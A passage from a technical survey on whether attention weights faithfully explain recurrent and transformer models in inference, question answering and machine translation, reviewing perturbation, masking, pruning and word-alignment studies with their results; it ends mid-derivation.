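The networks differ in other ways too, such as their word vectors, so small differences between rows mean little. But a network with equal weights and two routes beats a network with learned weights and one route by almost 5 points. Inference requires some connection between the sentences, and attention is only one way to provide it. This undermines the claim that attention is necessary for pair-sequence tasks as a class. (Transformers are a separate case. DistilBERT, a small one that Neely and colleagues also tested, lost 10 points on SNLI, but its attention also does the work of an encoder.)

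Jain and Wallace's networks are harder to classify. Their formula passes only the weighted sum to the output layer, as does the one in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020). However, Jain and Wallace print a single formula for all their tasks, and it may simplify the pair models. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021), which reused their recurrent model and datasets, warns that bias in the second text can keep performance up even after every word of the first is masked. That would be difficult if the weighted sum were the only route to the output, because masked positions are nearly alike and the sum would vary little with the weights. If the hypothesis does have a direct route to the output, altering the weights should change the output less than it does for Vashishth and colleagues.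 A small change would then not show that the weights are unfaithful, because the network might have taken the answer directly from the hypothesis.

### Necessary weights that highlight the wrong words

In some models, the hypothesis can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. If the output layer is linear, as in Jain and Wallace's formula, the entailment score minus the contradiction score is then a weighted average of that difference at each position of the premise. An average can't be positive unless at least one of its terms is. So if the same premise is to entail one hypothesis and contradict another, the encoder must produce at least one position that favours each label before it has any information about the hypothesis. The hypothesis then determines the prediction by setting the weights on these positions.

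The encoder need not put these preferences on the words that justify them. For example, an invented network with two labels reads the premise "the dog is black". Its encoder mixes context and produces a preference for entailment of +3 at "the", −3 at "dog", and 0 at "is" and "black". For the hypothesis "the dog is dark", the network puts 0.85 of the weight on "the" and 0.05 on each other word. The weighted sum is 0.85 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.4, which gives entailment a probability of 0.92. For "the dog is white", the network puts 0.85 on "dog" instead, and the probability is 0.08.

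With equal weights, the total is 0 and the probability is 0.5 for both hypotheses. This network depends entirely on its attention weights, so testing it with equal or shuffled weights would show large effects. But the heat maps highlight "the" and "dog", while both answers depend on "black", which gets a weight of 0.05 each time. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply in these tests even when the heat map doesn't highlight the word that determines the answer.

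Mohankumar and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the Quora question pairs, using one question as the query to weight the words of the other. Punctuation made up 11.6% of the tokens but received 23.0% of the attention. They suspect that each position vector summarises the whole sentence, so attending to a question mark works as well as attending to a content word. When they changed the training to make the position vectors less alike, punctuation's share of attention fell to 3.4% and accuracy hardly changed (78.7% before, 78.4% after).

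### Shuffled and adversarial weights

When attention is the only route between the two texts, shuffling the weights has the same limitation as making them equal. The shuffled weights no longer fall on the positions that match the question or hypothesis, so the connection is lost. This explains why the SNLI network's score fell by nearly the same amount with shuffled weights (41.0 points) as with equal weights (42.9 points).

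Jain and Wallace also ran the permutation test on SNLI and CNN. They plot the results and discuss them with those for text classification. Across the datasets, they found many cases where one position had a large weight but shuffling the weights barely changed the output. They treat the positive diabetes records as an exception.

Wiegreffe and Pinter saw a second exception in the same plots, the CNN task, which they say in a footnote "produces considerable difficulty to manipulate its scores by random permutation". They probably mean that shuffling the attention weights on this task seldom left the output unchanged, since the footnote supports an argument about how easily a two-label classifier gives the same output under different weights. The literal reading, that shuffling rarely moved the scores, doesn't fit the accuracy figures, because shuffling took Vashishth and colleagues' network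 on the CNN task from 63.4% to 8.6%.

Their explanation is that question answering is more open-ended, since a CNN question has many candidate answers instead of two labels. Article length probably matters too. The average CNN article has 761 words, so if it mentions the right entity ten times, shuffling moves the attention peak to one of those mentions about 1.3% of the time. Both explanations would also apply to a single long document with many possible labels, so neither depends on there being two texts.

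Jain and Wallace's adversarial search looks for very different weights that preserve the output, and it succeeded on some questions. One CNN question is about a minister who found a security camera pointed at a shop's changing room. The adversarial weights shifted the emphasis from one mention of the minister to another, but the output changed by only 0.005. In a bAbI story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The adversarial weights changed the output by 0.003.

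Wiegreffe and Pinter object that these alternatives unsurprisingly select another occurrence of the correct word, because an LSTM's vector at each position still depends strongly on the word there. The objection is fair if only the answer matters, because both maps would highlight the minister's name. It is less convincing if the reader wants to use the map to find the supporting sentence. In the bAbI story, "garden" in the sentence about John gives the same answer as "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, but only Sandra's sentence is evidence for it.

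The SNLI example is harder to dismiss. The premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop and holding up his bike, and the hypothesis is that a man is running on foot. The search found weights that emphasized different words but changed the output by only 0.002. Even if the hypothesis could affect the classifier only through the attention weights, more than one set of weights could produce the same label. This is expected algebraically, because a 40-word premise has 40 weights and the output layer computes only three scores from them.

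### Erasing the most heavily weighted positions

Erasure is a better test for these networks because it removes one position and leaves the rest of the connection in place. Like Serrano and Smith, Vashishth and colleagues compared erasing the position with the highest attention weight with erasing a random one. On text classification, the two erasures had similar effects even when the weights differed greatly. On inference and question answering, erasing the highest-weighted position changed the output considerably more than erasing a random one.

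Mohankumar and colleagues used the longer version of Serrano and Smith's test, erasing positions from the top of the ranking until the decision changed. On question answering, an ordinary LSTM changed its answer after few erasures. They found that the weights tend to fall on the answer, which is usually a word or phrase in the passage, so once that position was erased, the network could no longer get the answer from the passage. On the Quora pairs, they had to erase many more positions before the decision changed. They attribute this to the task, since judging a paraphrase requires the whole sentence.

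Attention in these question-answering networks works partly as a pointer. The weights can faithfully show where the network got its answer but reveal little about how it chose that place. For the question "Where is Sandra?", a heat map with all its weight on "garden" only repeats the answer. The important step is matching "Sandra" in the question to "Sandra" in the story. This happens when the layer scores a vector at "garden" into which the encoder has already mixed Sandra's name, so the heat map doesn't show the match. In inference, the premise contains no answer to point to, so good results on question answering don't automatically apply.

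### Human judgements of the weights

Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant, both for IMDB film reviews and for 200 bAbI examples, half of them with shuffled weights. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI. Each example has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the annotators judged the words relevant and whether the model was right.

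| | Relevant words, right answer | Irrelevant words, right answer | Relevant words, wrong answer | Irrelevant words, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 79.5% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| IMDB, shuffled | 9.5% | 74.5% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| bAbI, original | 97.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 9.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% | 63.5% |

With the original weights, the annotators found the words with the highest weights relevant in 98.5% of the bAbI examples. Shuffling the weights cut the bAbI model's accuracy from 98% to 24%, while the review classifier lost 7 points. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the reasoning behind the output in tasks that link two texts, but not in single-sequence tasks.

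The annotators' answers show that the bAbI weights are plausible, and the fall in accuracy shows that the network needs them. Neither result establishes that the weights are faithful. Plausibility is a different property from faithfulness, and on bAbI accuracy would fall in any network whose question had lost its only route to the classifier.

Comparing the shuffled examples with each other is more informative, because the link to the question is broken in all of them and only the placement of the weights varies. On bAbI, 22% of the shuffled maps put more weight on relevant words, and the model was right in 43% of these (9.5 out of 22). When the map put more weight on irrelevant words, the model was right in 19% (14.5 out of 78). On IMDB the figures are 79% and 85%, so weighting relevant words did not raise accuracy. This is some evidence that the bAbI network's output depends on the words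 people consider relevant. But it rests on about 22 stories, and story length could account for part of it, since in a short story a shuffled weight is more likely to land on a relevant word and a guess is more likely to be right.

The task does not guarantee a sensible-looking map either. Mohankumar and colleagues showed annotators pairs of heat maps for the same example, one from an ordinary LSTM and one from a network trained to keep its position vectors different. On the bAbI questions that need one statement, the annotators preferred the modified network's map in 99.0% of cases, although the two networks had almost the same accuracy (99.1% and 100%). They also preferred it for 88.4% of Quora pairs and 62.2% of SNLI pairs. The annotators might still have judged the ordinary LSTM's bAbI maps relevant in a yes-or-no question, since they were only asked which map was better.

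### Masking words and retraining

Comparing attention with other measures of importance is even less reliable for two texts than for one. Neely and colleagues ranked the words of each input by attention and by five other explanation methods, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau. For the LSTM, average agreement among all the methods was 0.42 on film reviews and 0.23 on text pairs. Two of the established methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients, agreed at 0.65 on IMDb but only 0.27 on SNLI. Neely and colleagues point out that if two words together produce a contradiction, there is no correct answer to which word matters more. They advise researchers to stop using agreement as a test of quality. Their reasoning also weakens the case that Jain and Wallace built on low correlations for these tasks.

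Madsen and colleagues designed a test that needs no second ranking. They train a network, mask the 10% of words with the most attention, and train a new network on the masked texts. They then compute the new network's attention, mask another 10%, and repeat until every word is masked. If the words with the most attention are the ones that matter, performance should fall faster than when they mask words at random. Recomputing the weights at each step accounts for redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", "liked" still shows the sentiment after "great" is masked, but the next network should then put its weight on "liked".

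This procedure avoids the main problem with equal weights because every network learns its own attention, so information from the hypothesis or question can always reach the classifier. It also masks words before the encoder runs, so it tests words rather than position vectors. The hypothetical network that highlighted "the" and "dog" would do badly, because masking those words would leave "black" in place.

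Their score is the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the measure being tested. They express it as a percentage of the area between the random curve and the performance with every word masked. A score of zero means the measure is no better than random. The table gives the scores for the recurrent network. The three alternatives to attention are the gradient itself, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

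| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI, one statement | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two statements | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three statements | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
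| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

On SNLI, attention is clearly the best of the four measures, and two of the gradient measures are worse than random. A low correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients on that dataset would count against Integrated Gradients. Attention also does well on bAbI, especially for the first 10% or 20% of words, after which the rankings become noisy. These results are the best evidence that, in recurrent networks for these tasks, attention tends to fall on words that matter.

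Because each step trains a new network, the scores describe an architecture on a dataset, and any single trained network could be better or worse. The scores on the harder bAbI tasks are also less reliable. The recurrent networks of Madsen and colleagues correctly answered only 68% of the two-statement questions and 60% of the three-statement ones, with large differences between runs. Vashishth and colleagues report 95.8% and 92.8% with a similar design, and neither paper explains the gap.

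Not all the single-sequence tasks in the table have low scores. The diabetes records score 66.5, the same as the simplest bAbI task and far above SNLI, although each record is a single text with a yes-or-no label. SNLI's score of 36.5 is closer to that of the IMDB film reviews. The high-scoring tasks are those where a few words seem to determine the answer, such as a place name in a bAbI story or, probably, a few telling terms in a discharge summary.

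## Translation, where the decoder reads the source through attention

Each word of a translation usually comes from a different part of the source sentence, which makes attention hard to replace. But many words are easy to guess from the ones just before them, and the attention weights may have little influence on those words.

### How the decoder chooses a word

The recurrent translator in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) is typical. An encoder turns the m words of the source into vectors h₁ to h_m. The decoder then goes through three steps for each output word yₜ:

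1. It updates its state from the previous output word, its previous state and the previous context vector: sₜ = f(yₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁).
2. It uses the new state as the query for the attention layer, which scores each source position as sₜᵀWhᵢ and returns a new context vector, cₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢhᵢ.
3. It computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary from both vectors, softmax(g(sₜ, cₜ)).

The state sₜ sets the weights in step 2 and also feeds directly into the output in step 3. This second route is an alternative path, like the one in the inference network of Rocktäschel and colleagues, and it carries information about everything the decoder has written so far. After "ladies and", for example, a decoder can produce "gentlemen" with little information from the source. The state also contains information that earlier steps took from the source, which it receives through cₜ₋₁.

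If every weight is 1/m, cₜ is the same average of the source vectors at every step. The decoder still receives information from the source, whereas equal weights in the one-route inference networks cut off the hypothesis completely. But the decoder can no longer select from the source, so it has to use its own state to track what it has already translated and extract the next word from an average of the whole sentence.

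### Equal weights on captions and on news

Vashishth and colleagues tested recurrent English-to-German translation models on Multi30k image captions and on translated newspaper articles from News Commentary. For additive and dot-product attention, the table shows BLEU with the learned weights and the change in BLEU under each alteration of those weights.

| Dataset and form of attention | BLEU with learned weights | Retrained with equal weights | Equal weights at run time only | Shuffled weights at run time |
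|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30k, additive | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Multi30k, dot product | 31.5 | −10.6 | −29.7 | −30.1 |
| News Commentary, additive | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |
| News Commentary, dot product | 12.7 | −8.8 | −12.0 | −12.2 |

To interpret these losses, it helps to know how BLEU works. It measures what share of the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in a translation also occur in a human reference translation. These four shares, p₁ to p₄, combine as

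BLEU = 100 × min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼

where c is the length of the translation and r the length of the reference, so a translation that is too short loses points. Suppose the reference is "the dog runs on the beach" and the translation is "the beach runs on the dog". All six words match, as do four of the five pairs, but only one of the four triples and none of the three runs of four. The product is zero, and so is the score. (Researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before taking the shares, so one bad sentence does not have this effect.) BLEU therefore falls quickly when a translator has the right words in the wrong order.

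BLEU points are not equivalent across the two datasets, so proportional losses are a better comparison. Both translators with additive attention lose 94% of their score when their attention weights are made equal at run time. When they are retrained with equal weights, the caption translator loses 33% and the news translator loses 69%.

Length is a likely reason, as it was for the film reviews. A caption is perhaps a dozen words long, so equal weights dilute each word only about half as much as in a 25-word news sentence. Captions also tend to follow a few patterns ("a man in a red hat is ..."), so a decoder can guess more words from the ones before them. Vashishth and colleagues did not test either explanation. The news translator was also poor to begin with, so part of the contrast may come from how well each network had learned.

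### Which attention a transformer needs

A translation transformer has self-attention in the encoder and the decoder, and cross-attention between them. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled a trained transformer's attention weights layer by layer, shuffling cross-attention and the first step of the decoder did the most damage. They explain that this almost stops information from flowing from the encoder to the decoder.

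*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) trained transformers whose self-attention weights do not depend on the words. Each head puts about 0.40 of its weight on a central position, 0.24 on each neighbour, and 0.05 on each position two away. The centre is the previous or next token in the encoder, and the current or previous token in the decoder.

To match positions in sentences of different lengths for cross-attention, they multiplied the output word's position by the ratio of average source length to average target length. English sentences average 28.5 tokens and German ones 29.6, so the ratio is 0.96, and the weights for the tenth German token centre on about the ninth or tenth English token. They also trained a version with one learned cross-attention head, in the last decoder layer, and everything else fixed. The table gives BLEU for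 five of their eight datasets.

| Dataset | Training pairs | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | All fixed except one cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, talks | 0.2 million | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English–Japanese, talks | 0.2 million | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| English–Romanian | 0.6 million | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
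| English–German, larger set | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixing the self-attention weights lowers BLEU by at most 1.2 points in the table, while fixing the cross-attention weights as well lowers it by 4.7 to 10.3 points. The two datasets of talks are about the same size, but fixing all the weights lowers BLEU by 30% into German and 49% into Japanese. We would expect a larger loss into Japanese if the weights mainly have to handle differences in word order, because matching words by their approximate position fails more often between English and Japanese. Fixed weights still give 21.1 BLEU into German, so a decoder can do a good deal with a fixed window onto the source and its own previous words.

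Results from these networks also support the length explanation for the captions. On the larger English–German set, the gap between the fully fixed network and the ordinary one widened as sentences got longer. With only self-attention fixed, the gap stayed roughly constant.

You et al. gave the networks pairs of German sentences, a correct translation and a copy with one error, and checked which one each network assigned the higher probability. When the error was a missing "kein" ("no" or "not a"), accuracy fell from 91.4% with learned attention to 79.9% with all attention fixed. When the error was an added "kein", accuracy rose from 94.8% to 98.7%. The fully fixed network apparently tends to assign higher probability to the version without "kein" regardless of the English source, as a decoder might if it relied more on how common a German sentence is.

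Self-attention is still useful when its weights are fixed. On English–Romanian, removing self-attention altogether lowered BLEU from 33.0 to 27.0, whereas fixing its weights lowered BLEU by 0.1. You et al. suspect that the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, make up for the loss of learned weights. Removing those layers from a four-layer model lowered BLEU by 3.2 points with fixed self-attention and by 1.8 with learned self-attention.

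Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a trained English–French transformer without retraining it. The model had six layers of 16 heads for each kind of attention. They first removed heads one at a time. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads changed BLEU significantly when removed, and removing four of them raised it. They then cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. This changed BLEU by no more than 0.24 points in each of the first four cross-attention layers, but lowered it by 1.55 points in the fifth and 13.56 in the last.

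When heads were pruned from one type of attention at a time, across all layers, translation quality collapsed once more than 60% of the cross-attention heads were gone. With only 20% of the encoder or decoder self-attention heads left, the model still scored around 30 BLEU, compared with 36 for the full model.

This is compatible with the result of You and colleagues, whose transformers lost only one to four points with a single learned cross-attention head. Those transformers trained with one head from the start, while Michel and colleagues removed heads from a network that had learned to use 16. As with the film-review classifiers, a trained model can depend heavily on something the task hardly requires. Removing a head also removes the vectors it passes on, so the pruning results concern whole heads and not only their attention weights.

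### Altering the weights for one word

These results all concern whether the model needs attention, not whether its attention weights are faithful. In one example from Moradi and colleagues, a translation model translates the German "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar". When they moved the largest weight to "alle" ("all") and gave "verfügbar" no weight, the model still produced "accessible".

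They repeated this kind of test on 139,465 output tokens from a German–English LSTM translator. For each token, they kept the model's original preceding words, altered the attention weights at that step only, and checked whether the most probable word stayed the same. They shuffled the weights so that the top position changed, made them all equal, or erased the largest one. If any of these three alterations left the word unchanged, they counted the word as having contradictory weights. They used the other four alterations in the table to study how the decoder uses its context vector.

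| Weights at the altered step | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight erased | 52% | 15% |
| Any of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| All weight on the top position | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest shared equally | 86% | 86% |
| Final encoder vector only | 20% | 2% |
| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |

Function words here include punctuation as well as words with little meaning of their own, such as "the", "of" and "is". They make up 68% of the output (coincidentally the same as the share with contradictory weights), so about 53% of all tokens stayed the same under at least one of the three alterations.

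This is compatible with the caption translator's 94% loss of BLEU under equal weights, because Vashishth and colleagues altered the weights at every step, so each wrong word became part of the input for the next. In the experiment by Moradi and colleagues, equal weights at one step left about 40% of tokens unchanged overall. If each token in a run of four had an independent 40% chance of staying the same, the whole run would stay the same less than 3% of the time, even without errors carrying over. BLEU depends on runs of up to four words, so it would fall sharply.

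Words survive most often when the previous words make them likely. Among content words, "bit" survived in 88% of cases, "course" in 87% and "thank" in 83%, presumably in phrases like "a little bit", "of course" and "thank you". The ending "'t", as in "don't", survived in 96%. For such words the decoder relies largely on the alternative path, so a heat map of the source is a poor guide to why it produced them.

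The end-of-sentence token is an extreme case, and survived in 94% of its 6,748 occurrences. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to decoder units that track the length of the translation, which other researchers had found earlier. They warn against using attention weights to work out why a translation model stopped too soon and left part of the source untranslated, although an engineer might consult a heat map for this kind of fault.

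The decoder cannot work from its own words alone, however. With all the weights set to zero, no content words survived, and the only function words that did were commas. Commas make up 8,582 of about 95,000 function words, or 9%, so nearly every comma must have survived. Moradi and colleagues take this to mean that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without the source, but a decoder that wrote a comma every time it received an empty context vector would get the same result. Training never produces an empty context vector, so this test probably understates what the alternative path can do.

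Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. Their evidence is strong for function words, but their table supports a more favourable view for content words. Putting all the weight on the top position left 83% of content words unchanged, while erasing that position left only 15% unchanged. In most cases, the model could produce the word using only the vector with the largest weight, and did not produce it without that vector. For function words, the figures are 71% and 52%, so the top position made much less difference.

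The 21% is also a loose estimate. It could be too low, because they tried only three kinds of alteration and others might have preserved more words. But it could also be too high. Equal weights still include the correct source word, so they hardly contradict the original weights, and erasing the top position may leave a neighbour whose vector contains much of the same information, because the recurrent encoder mixes context.

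### A score for faithfulness

Two years later the same researchers turned the procedure into a score. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, define the faithfulness of a model M as

F(M) = number of output tokens that change under all three alterations / number of output tokens

An ordinary German–English translation model scored 76% for content words and 32% for function words, and a Czech–English one scored 78% and 33%. By part of speech, the German–English scores ranged from 84% for numbers to 13% for particles, with nouns at 63% and verbs at 47%. This fits the role of the alternative path, since a number can rarely be predicted from the previous words.

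They then trained the translators to score higher. The usual training loss rewards a high probability for the correct word. They added a second term, log p(ŷ | x, altered weights), which penalises the network if its original choice of word, ŷ, stays probable after the weights are altered. The network learned badly with both terms from the start, so they trained it normally before adding the second. The score for content words rose to 89% in both language pairs, and for function words to 82% for Czech and 86% for German. BLEU also rose slightly, from 19.7 to 20.4 and from 24.9 to 25.2.

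If anything, the weights became slightly less concentrated in the process. When Moradi and colleagues trained another network to concentrate its weights, the heat maps became much sharper and easier to read, but no more faithful. The score stayed at 76% for German content words and fell from 78% to 73% for Czech ones.

F(M) measures, word by word, how much the output depends on the attention weights, so it is closer to a measure of necessity than of faithfulness. The invented inference network that highlighted "the" and "dog" when the answer depended on "black" could score 100%, because its output changes when the weights do. A low score is more informative, because a heat map explains little about an output word that stays the same when its weights are shuffled.

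Training on the score is also a problem because the training and the measurement use the same three alterations. A decoder could learn to recognise an unusual context vector and respond with a different word, which would raise F(M) without making the original heat map more accurate. The gain in BLEU suggests that the training also had a more useful effect, perhaps making the decoder rely less on guessing from its own words. Moradi and colleagues expect larger models to score lower, because their decoders are better at guessing the next word.

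### Attention on the full stop

In a transformer, the attention weights for an output word often fall on the source sentence's full stop or end-of-sentence marker. This looks like an error if the weights are meant to show which source word the translator used. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that this pattern accounts for most such errors, 60.6% in the cross-attention layer that otherwise matched source and target words best. They also found that the model uses the attention it places on these tokens.

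Cross-attention adds up the value vectors of the source tokens and then adds the result to the decoder's own representation of the words so far:

output = sₜ + Σⱼ αₜⱼvⱼ

In the trained transformers, the value vector of the end marker or the full stop had a length close to zero. If such a token gets a weight of 0.9, the remaining source words share 0.1, and the weighted sum is about a tenth of its usual size. Leaving aside a final transformation and a normalisation, the output then depends almost entirely on sₜ. The weight on this token therefore controls how much of the source reaches the output. Across five training runs from different random starting points, the token with the near-zero vector was usually the end marker but sometimes the full stop, so its role comes from training rather than from its meaning.

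To check what the output depended on, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the source words and measured how much the probability of each output word varied, then did the same to the words the model had already written. In one example, "gentlemen" depended mostly on the words already written, especially "ladies", though most of the attention weight was on the end of the source. The model wrote the surname "Burtone" in three pieces. The first depended almost entirely on the source, and the later ones also depended on the first. Over the whole test set, 49% of prepositions and similar words had more than half their attention weight on the final source tokens, compared with 7% of numbers.

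These weights can indicate whether the source mattered, but they are a misleading guide to which word mattered. A heat map that multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector would show both, because the full stop would fade and leave a pale row. The evidence for this account is mostly correlational, though. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced it in detail through one sentence and then counted word types across the rest. They removed the final tokens from the heat maps but not from the running model, so they did not show how the output would change if the decoder could no longer shut out the source this way.

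### Agreement with human word alignment

Researchers often judge cross-attention against word alignments, in which people mark the source word or words that each target word translates. The usual score is the alignment error rate. It compares a set of proposed links, A, with the links that annotators consider sure, S, and a larger set that they consider possible, P:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

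Zero is perfect agreement. For attention, A normally links each target word to the source word with the largest weight.

*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compares two recurrent German–English translators on 508 hand-aligned sentences. Only one of them feeds the result of each attention step into the next. That model translated better, with a BLEU of 27.2 against 23.9, and its attention matched the hand alignments more closely, with an alignment error rate of 0.37 against 0.60. GIZA++, a statistical program built for alignment, had an error rate of 0.31.

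Within the better translator, attention closer to the human alignment did not always accompany more accurate prediction. On average, only 54% of the attention fell on the aligned words, with 68% for nouns and 49% for verbs. Measured across all the weights, attention for verbs was almost twice as far from the human alignment as attention for nouns, but the translator predicted verbs more accurately. When it produced a verb, 16% of the attention outside the aligned words went to adverbs and negation, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. To translate a German verb into English, a decoder needs the verb's tense and whether its subject is singular, and that information is often in those other words.

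Ghader and Monz conclude that attention to unaligned words is useful and that training the attention for verbs to match the alignments would do harm. This is plausible, but they did not test it by altering the weights. Verbs could also be easier to predict from the English words already written, which would make the spread-out attention harmless rather than useful. The later scores from Moradi and colleagues, 47% for verbs against 63% for nouns, at least partly support this second explanation.

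Attention weights can match a human alignment without being faithful, or the reverse. The heat map for "accessible" matches the human alignment exactly, but the decoder produced the same word when its attention was elsewhere. Weight on the full stop matches no human alignment, but it can correctly indicate that the decoder ignored the source. In addition, when a translation model makes a mistake, the human alignment for the reference translation does not cover the word the model wrote, and mistakes are where people most want an explanation.

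The timing of the weights shows even more clearly that alignment and faithfulness are different. A transformer's decoder takes the word it has just written as input for the next step, so researchers can match the weights at that step to either the word coming out or the word going in. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's experiments, the alignment error rate was 47.7% for the word coming out and 29.8% for the word going in. However, the model has already chosen the word going in when it computes these weights, so they cannot have influenced that choice. Ignoring the final tokens reduced the two rates to 39.3% and 23.5%. The second is close to the 21.0% that GIZA++ achieved on this test, but these lower error rates are not evidence of faithfulness.

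*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tests attention in speech translation without human alignments. It masks random parts of a recording 20,000 times and measures how much each masking changes the probability of each output word. It does the same with the encoder's output vectors, then correlates both maps of importance with the cross-attention weights. For a mid-sized model translating English speech into Italian, the correlation was 0.55 for the recording and 0.66 for the encoder's vectors. For a larger model translating from Italian, the figures were 0.49 and 0.63.

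Attention applies directly to the encoder's vectors, so we would expect context mixing to produce the higher correlation there. But the correlation is still well below 1, and context mixing in the encoder cannot explain the remaining gap. The "half" in the title comes from treating a correlation of about 0.5 as half of the relevance, but two measures with that correlation share only a quarter of their variance. A more direct test on speech recognition gave a similar ranking. Papi and colleagues removed the parts of the recording with the highest values in each map and scored the map by how much the transcript worsened, with 100 as the best possible score. Cross-attention scored 41, the masking map at the same coarse resolution scored 53, and the masking map in full detail scored 91.

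### Translation by large language models

Most large language models have no separate encoder and no cross-attention. The source text, the instruction to translate and the translation so far form one sequence, and the model has to find the source words in it through self-attention. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses this self-attention to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The system prompts Gemma 4, a language model from Google, with the words heard so far to draft the next part of the translation. It then accepts the draft up to the first word whose attention peaks too close to the end of the words heard so far, or beyond it, since more speech might change the translation there.

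Only a few heads align words well. Fuxa and Macháček scored all 336 heads against word alignments from another language model and kept the best eight for each language pair. From English to German, these eight combined put the most weight on the correct source word for 90.4% of aligned words, compared with 68.5% for all the heads combined. Even so, in a sample of 78 prompts, the draft words placed only 17% of their attention on the source and 81% on other parts of the prompt, including the instructions and the translation so far. In a decoder with cross-attention, the weights over the source always sum to 1, so a heat map of the source would not show how much attention goes elsewhere.

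Good alignment is enough for the system to match a draft word to its source word, so the weights do not need to be faithful. The better alignment did not improve the translations. The quality score was 0.879 with the eight heads and 0.885 with all 336, although using eight was slightly faster.

*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three types of attention head among those that matter most for translating between Chinese and English. Source heads attend to the words of the source text. Indicator heads attend to signs that the task is translation, such as the name of a language or a colon. Positional heads spread their attention evenly over the input. A heat map of an indicator head may be quite faithful without showing anything about why the model chose one word over another.

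*Translation Heads* (2026) separates heads that encode which language to write in from heads that encode the meaning to preserve. The two groups barely overlap. When the source language was English, disabling the language heads made translation collapse, while disabling the meaning heads degraded it more gradually. Like the pruning by Michel and colleagues, this tests whether the heads are necessary, not whether their attention weights are faithful.

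These heads also contribute to tasks other than translation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that disabling the ten heads most associated with translation made two language models worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in all eight languages tested. That test has no source text, so at least part of what these heads contribute is unrelated to selecting a source word.

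## Recurrent, convolutional and context-free encoders

An attention weight multiplies a position's vector, and the encoder determines how much of that vector comes from the word at that position. Several groups of researchers tested how much this matters by changing only the encoder and keeping the task and the attention layer the same. In general, the less context an encoder mixes in, the better the weights reflect what the output depended on. Simpler encoders are almost as accurate on some classification tasks, but on one question-answering task they answer fewer than half as many questions correctly.

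### How far each encoder carries information

A bidirectional recurrent encoder, such as an LSTM or the slightly simpler GRU, can carry information from any word to any position in the text. A convolutional encoder computes each position's vector from a window of neighbouring words. In the networks that Serrano and Smith trained, the widest window is five words, so each vector contains information from at most two neighbours on either side. Jain and Wallace used windows of up to seven words. A context-free encoder has no window. It either transforms each word's vector separately or passes it to the attention layer unchanged. (Jain and Wallace call their context-free encoder "average", which is confusing, because the attention layer above it still learns its weights.)

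Reach is only an upper limit on the context an encoder uses, since a recurrent network could learn to ignore distant words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the available context LSTM classifiers use in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. For each position, they calculated how strongly every word in the text influences the size of that position's vector, and then how evenly the words share this influence. A score of 0 means one word has all the influence, and 1 means all words have equal influence. The averages were 0.71 on IMDb, 0.75 on the baseball and hockey messages and 0.93 on SST. For texts of average length, these scores correspond to equal influence from about 40 of the 179 words in an IMDb review, or 15 of the 19 words in an SST sentence.

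### A simple model of context mixing

A toy model illustrates why this weakens the attention weights. Suppose the encoder blends each word's vector, xᵢ, with the average of all the word vectors in the text, x̄:

hᵢ = (1 − m)xᵢ + m x̄

The number m sets the amount of mixing. At m = 0 the encoder is context-free, and at m = 1 every position has the same vector. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the context vector is

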